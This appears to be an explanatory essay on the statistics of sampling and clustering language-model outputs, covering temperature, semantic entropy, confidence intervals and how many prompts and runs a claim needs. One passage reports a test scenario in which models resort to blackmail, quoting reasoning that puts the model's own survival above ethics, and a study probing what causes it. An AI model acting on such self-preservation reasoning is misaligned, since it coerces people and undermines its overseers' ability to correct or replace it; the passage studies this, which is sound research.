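# Generalising from small samples of language model outputs, and what clustering them can show

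## Sampled outputs, clusters and the claims made from them

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness at each step, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves therefore collect a sample of a few dozen or a few hundred answers and read them. When there are too many to read, they sort similar answers into groups, which is called clustering, and describe the groups. Safety testers use clustering, as do people who study why models make things up, and it has become common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. How reliable the conclusions are depends on what the researchers sampled and what kind of conclusion they draw.

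### From a prompt to a distribution over outputs

Models read and write text in tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the step that produces each new token. The model turns the text so far into a vector of numbers at every token position, and does so again in each of its layers. Each of these vectors is a hidden state. From the final hidden state at the last position the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

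pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model's learned weights. A decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature differs between the columns:

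| Next move | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely move, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The effect is largest for the rarest move, whose probability rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen as the temperature rises. So whether a claim like "this agent almost never denies a request" is true depends partly on the temperature. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make some outputs impossible.

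The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

When the model is given a prompt, every term is also conditional on that prompt. The result is a probability for every possible output, which is the model's sampling distribution for that prompt. (Statisticians use the same phrase differently, for the spread of an estimate over repeated samples.) The distribution is too large to write out in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens.

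A run is one independent sampling from a fixed model and prompt, and a trajectory is the complete output of a run. The word "trajectory" fits because one can follow an output as a path through its tokens, sentences, conversation turns or the hidden states behind them. Each token affects the probabilities of the next, so small early differences can grow. Given the same customer message, the support agent might look up an account in one run and escalate to a human in another.

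A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digit of a sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. A last-digit change can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026)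 explains. When the Thinking Machines researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### Seeing one output at a time

Most people see this distribution one output at a time. GROVE, a tool that displays many outputs as overlapping paths through a graph of words, grew out of interviews with 13 researchers who use language models. The interviewees already thought in terms of distributions. They wanted to find recurring templates and rare failures, and to see how changing a prompt affected the whole distribution of answers. But their usual tools gave them either a single output or many unsorted outputs in a notebook. One described a game of "whack-a-mole" in which superficial changes in phrasing or length had unintended effects on the results.

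GROVE argues that single outputs lead people to over-generalise from anecdotes as they revise their prompts. For example, someone might get a bad answer, rewrite the prompt, get a good answer and credit the rewrite, when the old prompt might have given a good answer if run again. The thirteen interviews are better evidence of the conditions for this mistake than of how often people make it.

A single output is sometimes a good guide to a model's other outputs. In one example from GROVE, a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess answered Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed. But stories about Seattle, sampled at temperature 1, diverged so much that the graph of them was unreadable. Someone who sees only one answer to each prompt can't tell whether further samples would be similar or very different.

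In a test, 36 participants were about 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse when they used a graph of the outputs instead of a plain list. The list worked better for detailed questions about a set of twenty outputs.

### Sorting answers by meaning

Suppose someone asks a model twenty times for the capital of Australia. Fourteen outputs name Canberra in various wordings, five name Sydney, and one is a refusal. All twenty might differ in their exact text, but sorting them by meaning gives three clusters, of 14, 5 and 1. A cluster is a group of trajectories, or parts of trajectories, that a stated procedure has put together. The definition includes the procedure because a different one could group the same outputs differently.

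Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and put two answers in the same cluster if each entailed the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They measured the spread of answers over clusters with the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of probability in cluster k. Estimated by counting, the shares for the Australian answers are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, which give an entropy of about 0.75 (with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 3.0 if all twenty strings were treated as unrelated, so most of the apparent variety was in the wording.

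Grouping answers by meaning helps to identify wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the entropy over meanings separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691. But on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and so scored a steady answer as uncertain. Whether they are the same answer depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

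Another way to sort outputs by meaning is to use embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts, produced so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) joins each answer to its question first, because "London" alone could answer many different questions, then embeds the pair and groups nearby vectors. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) does something similar with the outputs of an agent that decides on access requests. Its 98 answers fell into a cluster of 58 that a language model labelled "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", a cluster of 37 apologies and refusals, and three answers that each stood alone. The study treats those three as negligible, which is reasonable when looking for the usual outcomes but much less so when looking for a rare harmful one.

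Clustering appeals to interpretability researchers because it condenses large amounts of data. An AI agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and nobody reads thousands of such trajectories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models label incidents in each trajectory, merge the labels into categories and stop once new batches add almost nothing. On three benchmarks it produced 20, 17 and 13 categories, which covered 74 to 91 percent of the failure types that human experts listed independently.

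*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) applies the same idea to sampled solutions. After clustering them, the researchers inspect representative correct ones and merge clusters whose solutions follow the same procedure into one strategy. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) applies the idea to a model's internal activations, and describes a stretch of reasoning as a path through a few named phases.

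### Four kinds of claim

The twenty answers about Australia could support several statements, which need very different amounts of evidence.

An *existence* claim is a claim that a model can do something. A single answer of "Sydney" shows that this model, with this prompt and these settings, can get Australia's capital wrong. Not seeing a behaviour in a sample is much weaker evidence that the model can't produce it. At temperature 1, the support agent denies the request with probability 0.019, so a sample of twenty runs would contain no denials about 68 percent of the time.

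A *rate* claim is a numerical estimate of how often a model's outputs have some feature. If five out of twenty outputs have it, the estimated rate is 25 percent, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs and prompts.

A researcher making a *typology* claim goes further and holds that the outputs fall into these kinds. The same groups should then reappear when someone draws new outputs or changes an arbitrary detail of the procedure, and the members of each group should share what its label describes. Showing this is trivial for groups like Canberra and Sydney, but it takes most of the effort for groups like "strategies" or "phases of reasoning".

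A *mechanism* claim is that a particular internal state produces the output. Observing the two together is weak evidence for this. Testing it requires changing the state and seeing whether the output changes too.

People can easily slide from claiming that an output exists to claiming what caused it, especially with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a well-known test scenario, some models resort to blackmail, and their reasoning contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". We can safely claim that such sentences occur, but saying that a drive for self-preservation causes the blackmail is a claim about mechanism. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of that claim on the written reasoning. For each of four models, the study took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and regenerated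 the rest of the trace 100 times from each sentence. When the self-preservation content was absent from the whole trace, the distribution of outcomes hardly changed, with a divergence between 0.001 and 0.003, where 0 means no change. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

The gap also appears in the model's internal states. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid and collect a key to open a door. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence of the model's reasoning and clustered these averages. One cluster accounted for 14.0 percent of the sentences at the point where the model's preferred move settled, compared with 5.9 percent at matching positions elsewhere. This is decent support for a typology in which different kinds of internal state occur at different stages of a decision.

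In a separate experiment, Okcu and colleagues tried to control which move the model chose. They edited the hidden states at the last dozen tokens of reasoning, which a trained predictor could use to estimate how decided the model was. Pushing those states in a direction associated with a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the states entirely with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases. Adding a single sentence that recommended the model's second-choice move was more effective, making that move its first choice in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how firm the earlier preference was. The failed edits did not target the clusters themselves, so they don't undermine the typology, but the mechanism is still unknown. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might succeed.

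### What a claim is about

Researchers mean each of these claims to apply to a target population of prompts, runs, models and output lengths. A sample can be large on one of these dimensions and have only one case on another, as in a few of the experiments.

| Study | Prompts | Runs | Models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 tokens |
| Okcu and colleagues | 1 grid layout | 200 | 1 | about 16 decisions per run |
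| Macar and colleagues, résumé experiment | 8 résumés, with varied names | 500 per résumé and name | 1 | one full reasoning trace |
| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length answers | questions from 5 datasets | 10 per question | 6 | about 96 characters |

The grid study analysed 3,194 decisions, which is a lot of evidence for some purposes, but all of them come from one model walking around one 9 × 9 map. More walks on that map could not show whether a different map would have changed the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues covered many questions and several models, with only ten short answers to each question. Ten answers are enough to notice that a model's answers vary, but too few to reliably detect an answer it gives one time in fifty.

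How researchers choose a sample also narrows the population it represents. In the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, and sorted the sentences of its reasoning into 32 clusters per résumé to see which ones influenced the decision. They deliberately chose a model and prompts that produced varied answers. On the eight résumés, the model said yes 46.3 percent of the time on average. The findings therefore concern close calls. They don't cover a résumé that the model accepts in 99 runs out of 100, where different sentences may matter.

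Readers of a cluster-based claim also need to know whether the idea came before or after the data. Exploratory analysis searches data for a hypothesis, while confirmatory analysis uses new data to test a hypothesis fixed in advance. Clustering is usually exploratory, because the researcher learns from the output which groups there are. Lu and colleagues say explicitly that grounded theory, the social-science method their pipeline automates, builds categories from the data instead of testing existing hypotheses. They recommend it for unfamiliar tasks where nobody has a good theory yet. Once the categories are finished, they take them as given and use them to predict which trajectories fail.

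Someone reading the twenty answers about Australia might notice that all five "Sydney" answers are short, and wonder whether the model errs more when it answers briefly. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it came from those five answers, so they cannot serve as an independent test of it. The next step is to write the hypothesis down and run the prompt again.

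## How many prompts and how many runs a claim needs

Running the Australia prompt more times would give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "Sydney", but not of how often it gets capitals wrong, because that also depends on which countries people ask about. Someone who can collect only, say, 100 outputs has to choose between more prompts and more runs of each prompt, and the best choice depends on which of these claims they want to make.

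### One prompt

Five of the twenty answers named Sydney, a rate of 25 percent. The usual margin of error assumes that estimated rates follow a bell curve around the true rate:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. The factor 1.96 makes this a 95 percent interval, which means the interval should contain the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole study. For the Sydney answers, the interval is 6 to 44 percent.

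The Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples. It contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For five out of twenty, the interval runs from 11 to 47 percent. So twenty runs are enough to establish that "Sydney" is neither a fluke nor the model's usual answer, but the true rate could be one in nine or nearly one in two. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of runs, and getting this one down to about four points either way would take 400 runs.

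A behaviour that never appears needs its own calculation. If its true rate is p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For twenty runs the rule gives an upper limit of 15 percent, and the exact figure is 13.9 percent. An agent that denied no requests in twenty runs might therefore still deny one in eight. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 ends at 16 percent.)

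The same arithmetic gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare behaviour. The customer-support agent from the earlier example denies requests with probability 0.019 at temperature 1, so a tester would need 157 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one denial. At temperature 0.5 the probability is about one in a thousand, and the tester would need about 3,000 runs.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines the effects of using the bell-curve formula on small samples. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. Some of the failures are obvious. If a behaviour appears in none or all of twenty runs, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. If it appears in one, two or three runs, the lower end of the interval is a negative rate.

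Other failures show up only in simulation. Bowyer and colleagues generated 80,000 small data sets with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals based on the bell curve contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval came close to 95 percent, as did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

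Bowyer and colleagues do not give a sample size above which the bell-curve formula is safe, because it depends on the setting. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and is no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to look for a threshold.

### Several prompts

Now suppose that a researcher wants an average over a whole population of prompts and samples N of them, with R runs each. Every prompt has its own true rate. The average is uncertain partly because the researcher might have picked unusually easy or hard prompts, and partly because each prompt's rate is itself an estimate from a few runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of the average as

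Var = (1/N) × (σ_b² + μ_w / R)

where σ_b² is the variance of the true rates between prompts, and μ_w is the average variance within a prompt, from one run to the next. The number of runs R divides only the second term. More runs make each prompt's rate more precise, but they can't compensate for having chosen few prompts.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w). For outcomes that are either yes or no, the two variances add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average rate. The formula then becomes

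Var = μ(1 − μ) / (NR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance of NR independent outputs. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which reusing prompts inflates that variance. Another run of an old prompt is as informative as a new prompt when ρ is 0, but adds nothing when ρ is 1, because each prompt then always gives the same result.

The formula gives the following results for a total of 100 outputs, an average rate of 0.5 and an intraclass correlation of 0.744, a value Zhou and colleagues measured.

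| Prompts × runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 74.7 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 × 10 | 7.7 | 13 | 0.14 |
| 20 × 5 | 4.0 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.7 | 57 | 0.066 |
| 100 × 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.05 |

Running 20 prompts five times each gives twice the standard error of running 100 prompts once each, although both produce 100 outputs. More runs of the same 20 prompts would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.096.

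Sometimes the researcher cares only about those twenty prompts. A company might, for example, have exactly twenty questions that its chatbot must answer correctly. The prompts are then not a sample from a larger set, so σ_b² drops out and the variance is μ_w / (NR). In the example, the standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.025. Treating the 100 outputs as independent gives 0.05, which is half the correct value for generalising to new prompts and twice the correct value for these twenty.

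### The LeetCode study

Zhou and colleagues found the same twofold errors in real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site that automatically tests submitted code. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompt templates, for a total of 15,840 runs. The temperature was 0.3 where the provider allowed it.

GPT-4.1 passed 59.6 percent of its 495 runs on 99 problems under the more detailed template. Pooling those runs as if they were independent gives an interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide if it is meant to cover new problems of this kind, but only 4.1 points wide for these 99 problems alone. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a factor of 1.96. In simulations matched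 to three of the models, pooled 95 percent intervals contained the average for new problems only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

Running the problems more often would not have helped much. Repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + μ_w/σ_b², which had a median of 1.34 across models. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only about 14 percent for the median model, and by 23 percent for the model whose answers varied most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems, so runs after the first usually added little information.

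If problems cost nothing, the best plan is therefore one run each on as many as possible. But good test problems with reliable answers are expensive. If a problem costs c_p to make and a run costs c_g, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

R* = √( (μ_w / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_g) )

runs per problem. With the LeetCode figures, five runs would be the best choice only if a new problem cost as much as 70 to 90 runs. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because a single run gives no way to separate the two variances.

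These numbers come from one benchmark of short Python tasks, and the problems were the latest ones available. They also depend heavily on temperature, since μ_w shrinks towards zero as the temperature does. Zhou and colleagues warn that their ceilings would not carry over to the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 that many code evaluations use, or to a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran 41 university-level data-science questions 100 times each with GPT-4o at temperature 1. On easy data-preparation questions, the scores did not vary at all. On hard questions about fitting predictive models, variability reached the maximum of their scale, which they describe as close to a coin toss between fully correct and failed answers. A single run of a question like that gives almost no information about how often the model answers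 it correctly.

The intraclass correlation can also differ between models on the same task. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions on behalf of 340 people, with ten runs per person. The correlation between runs for the same person ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on the other. Ten runs give hardly more information than one at a correlation of 0.98, but at 0.60 they cut the variance of the average to about 64 percent of its single-run value, which may justify the extra runs. So 0.744 is reasonable for a worked example but not for planning a study of a different task.

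### Telling two rates apart

Comparisons usually need more data than single estimates. In the LeetCode study, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95 percent level, including the whole top three. Pooled intervals would have made many of these differences look real.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works out how many prompts it takes to detect a difference δ between two models that answer the same prompts:

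N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D² / δ²

Here σ_D² is the variance of the difference in score on a single prompt, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If one model is right 65 percent of the time and another 60 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, N* is 1,028 prompts. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. The formula also applies to one model under two conditions, such as with and without a line in the prompt.

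Comparing two models takes fewer prompts when both answer the same ones, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired test. Even so, some benchmarks with thousands of questions are too small to support their own rankings. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten were too small to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions in the same subject.

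Smaller samples can still support coarser rankings. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt, using between 3 and 22 prompts per model. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last 99 percent of the time, which is decent evidence that it is the one to avoid. The top model kept first place only 68 percent of the time, so the evidence that it is the best is poor.

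### Prompts that share a source

Kotawala's adjustment for subjects points to a wider problem, that different prompts may be near-copies of each other. If a researcher writes ten questions and has a model paraphrase each one ten times, the resulting 100 prompts are not 100 independent samples. The design effect formula still applies, with paraphrases in place of runs.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school maths question into many variants by changing its details. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and changed only the number of templates they came from. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of a small maths model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. An ordinary confidence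 interval, which treats all 100 problems as independent, was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

About three quarters of the variance in success was between templates, close to the LeetCode figure for runs. If paraphrases resemble each other as much as these variants do, the ten questions with ten paraphrases each provide about as much information as 13 independent prompts.

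Sharing a source sometimes reduces precision less than this. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where only about 4 percent of the variance lay between projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects still raised the standard deviation by a quarter compared with choosing 40 at random, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

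Analysis can't fully correct for having collected data from very few sources. The standard method is to resample whole sources instead of single items, but two projects give almost nothing to resample. Nominal 95 percent intervals from this method contained the true score 53 percent of the time with two projects, and never with one. Qiu got much better results by taking the intraclass correlation from other data. With a correction from a pilot on 15 separate maths questions, the intervals for the concentrated samples contained the true score between 93 and 98 percent of the time.

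### When to stop running

The average over repeated runs of the same prompt always settles eventually. Many researchers would like a simple rule of repeating a prompt until this happens, but a settled average doesn't show that they have enough data for their claim.

Sarkar made this mistake and then documented it. The study counted the elements a model extracted from a prompt on each run, and looked for the smallest number of runs after which the running average stayed close to the long-run average. But the long-run average was the average of all the runs, so at the last run the test compared a number with itself and every prompt was bound to pass. Of 98 combinations of prompt and model, 48 passed only at that final step.

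The bias is already present before the last run. If single runs have standard deviation σ, the average of the first r runs typically lies σ/√r from the truth. Its typical distance from the average of all R runs is only

σ × √(1/r − 1/R)

because the two averages share r of their runs. After four runs out of five, the typical distance from the final average is 0.22σ, while the typical distance from the truth is 0.5σ. The result looks more than twice as settled as it is. A fair test would compare the running average with a separate set of runs.

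Another weakness of Sarkar's rule was that the documentation described the tolerance as relative to the average, but the code used an absolute tolerance of 0.05 elements. Of the 98 combinations, 50 settled before their last run under the absolute tolerance, compared with 80 under a relative tolerance of 5 percent. Sarkar concluded that the design could not support recommending any fixed number of runs.

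Choosing the number of runs by looking for where a curve flattens is not much better. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times, drew subsets of increasing size, and found that the standard deviation fell in proportion to 1/√N. It settled on 50 runs per image because the curve looked flat from there. But a curve of this form has no natural stopping point, and where it seems to flatten depends on how the axes are scaled. Going from 50 runs to 200 would still have halved the error. The choice also rested on a single image, and others may be harder to rate consistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had models grade answers 50 times per question, similarly reports diminishing returns after about 20 trials. That is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't establish whether 20 trials are precise enough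 for a particular purpose.

It is more sensible to decide on the required precision first. For one prompt, a target standard error of s takes σ²/s² runs, and a small pilot can supply σ. Researchers who want to compare prompts with each other often work with a reliability coefficient instead:

G = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w² / n)

where σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same prompt and n is the number of runs. G is close to 1 when differences between prompts are large compared with the remaining noise. Setting G to 0.8, a common threshold that *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also uses for agent tasks, gives n = 4 × σ_w² / σ_b².

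*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much the number of runs needed depends on the prompts. The study asked models to recommend brands and counted the brands in each answer. Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96, and one or two runs would have reached 0.8. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52, because the versions were so similar that there was little difference between them to detect. By the formula, reaching 0.8 on these versions would take about 54 runs if the reliability of five runs is 0.27 and about 18 if it is 0.52. If it is 0, no number of runs would be enough.

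An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper had recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone, such as 15 for a reliability of 0.81. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data. The current advice is to run a pilot and apply the formula. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.)

A study can report a reliability (G) of 0.96 and still have a poor estimate of how the model behaves on average. Large differences between prompts raise G because they make the prompts easier to tell apart, but they also raise σ_b², which makes the average over prompts less certain.

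### Kinds of answer not yet seen

In the cases so far, the researcher knew what to count. Someone making a typology claim also has to consider kinds of answer that have not appeared yet. These unseen kinds also matter for semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how widely answers spread over meanings.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) distinguishes the entropy from the ways of estimating it. The entropy is a fixed property of the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for deciding which answers mean the same. The number researchers calculate from ten answers is an estimate of it.

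The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed share of each meaning straight into the entropy formula. On average, it is too low. If a model gives two meanings equally often, the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. When a researcher samples two answers from it, they agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and otherwise the estimate is 0.69, so the average is 0.35. The estimate also can't exceed ln n, because n answers can show at most n meanings. With ten answers the limit is 2.30, but a model with twenty equally likely meanings has an entropy of 3.00.

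A correction has to estimate how much probability belongs to meanings that the sample missed. Good-Turing estimation does this by counting singletons, the meanings that appear exactly once. If f₁ of the n answers are singletons, the estimated missing probability is f₁/n and the estimated coverage is 1 − f₁/n. This works because, if we set one answer aside, its meaning is absent from the others exactly when it is a singleton. So f₁/n is the fraction of answers that would have added a new meaning if they had been sampled last.

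Suppose ten answers fall into four classes with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1. There are two singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 of the probability. Dividing the number of observed classes by the coverage gives an estimated total of 4 / 0.8 = 5 classes. The plug-in entropy is 1.17. A standard adjustment by the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen raises it to 1.45. The adjustment shrinks the observed shares by the coverage and gives extra weight to classes that a sample could easily have missed.

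The estimate of missing probability is more reliable than the estimate of the number of classes. Going from 0.8 to five classes assumes that the missing classes are about as common as the average observed class. But the missing 20 percent could be ten rare classes of 2 percent each, for a total of fourteen, and ten answers are too few to reliably distinguish the two cases.

Even the missing probability is very uncertain at this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from the statistical literature for the gap between the estimated and the true missing probability. With 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most

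1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

This is about 0.05 for 10,000 samples but 1.7 for ten, which guarantees nothing about a number between 0 and 1. Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, but an estimated coverage of 0.8 from ten answers is still a rough guess. The formula also fails at the extremes. With no singletons, it estimates that nothing is missing, and when every answer is a singleton, estimating the number of classes requires dividing by zero.

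McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the estimators on five models and four sets of questions. They also proposed a hybrid that avoids these breakdowns by making a second estimate of the number of classes, based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other, and using the larger of the two. They used the entropy from 100 answers per question as the reference. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten answers, with the range over the five models.

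| Questions | Plug-in | Chao and Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and every set of questions. The plug-in estimate was typically off by about 1.3 or 1.4 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers each. That is a large error, because ten answers can't give an estimate above 2.3.

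The reference is probably too low as well, because 100 answers also miss rare meanings. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters. The most important limitation for anyone who uses clusters is that McCabe and colleagues took the sorting into classes as given. Suppose the two singletons in the example are really the same answer, like the "1998" and "1 October 1998" that Farquhar and colleagues' method kept apart. The counts become 5, 3 and 2, the estimated coverage rises from 0.8 to 1, and the estimated number of classes falls from five to three. One doubtful decision about wording can therefore lead a reader to conclude that no classes are missing.

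Later methods get more out of small samples. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) uses a formula for the average probability that a sample of a given size misses. It shrinks the observed shares to make room for a missing probability m, spreads m over an estimated number of unseen classes, and finds the m for which the formula, applied to these adjusted shares, gives m again. With one unseen class, the counts 5, 3, 1 and 1 give a missing probability of about 0.12, compared with 0.2 from Good-Turing. In simulations with ten samples from each of 72 known distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error of the tested methods whenever there were more classes than samples. This is a cleaner test than a comparison with 100 answers from a model, because the true entropy was known.

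More answers improve the estimated number of classes, but slowly. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the number of classes found in 100 answers. Counting the observed classes gave an average error of 4.2 with five answers, 3.7 with ten and 1.5 with fifty. Their method, which again combines singleton counts with the similarity between answers, reduced these errors to 2.9, 3.0 and 1.1.

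A more accurate count does not always detect wrong answers better. In Pan and colleagues' tests with ten answers per question, the plug-in entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.705, slightly higher than their method's 0.694. A detector only has to rank questions by how uncertain the model is, and estimates that are all too low can still put the questions in the right order. The bias matters much more when reporting how many kinds of answer a model gives.

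Researchers can also give more runs to prompts with unclear results than to prompts that look settled. Ciosek and colleagues maintain a range of plausible values for each prompt's entropy and keep sampling until the range is narrow enough. Across data sets, their estimator matched the detection quality of the original method with 59 percent of the samples.

Good-Turing estimation assumes independent samples, but repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent. If a researcher pools five runs from each of twenty prompts, a kind of answer that only one prompt provokes may appear in all five of its runs. It then doesn't count as a singleton, although the next prompt could easily provoke another new kind. The researcher should instead treat each prompt as one sample and count the kinds of answer that appeared under exactly one prompt. If there are six, another prompt should add 6/20, or 0.3,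 new kinds on average. Ten more prompts would probably add about three, however many times the researcher had rerun the first twenty.

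## What a study of one model shows about others

A researcher who carefully samples both prompts and runs can describe one model accurately. But many papers draw conclusions about language models in general from tests of only one or a few. Psychologists once generalised in the same way from small samples of words, and their analysis of the problem applies to models with few changes.

### Fixed and random factors

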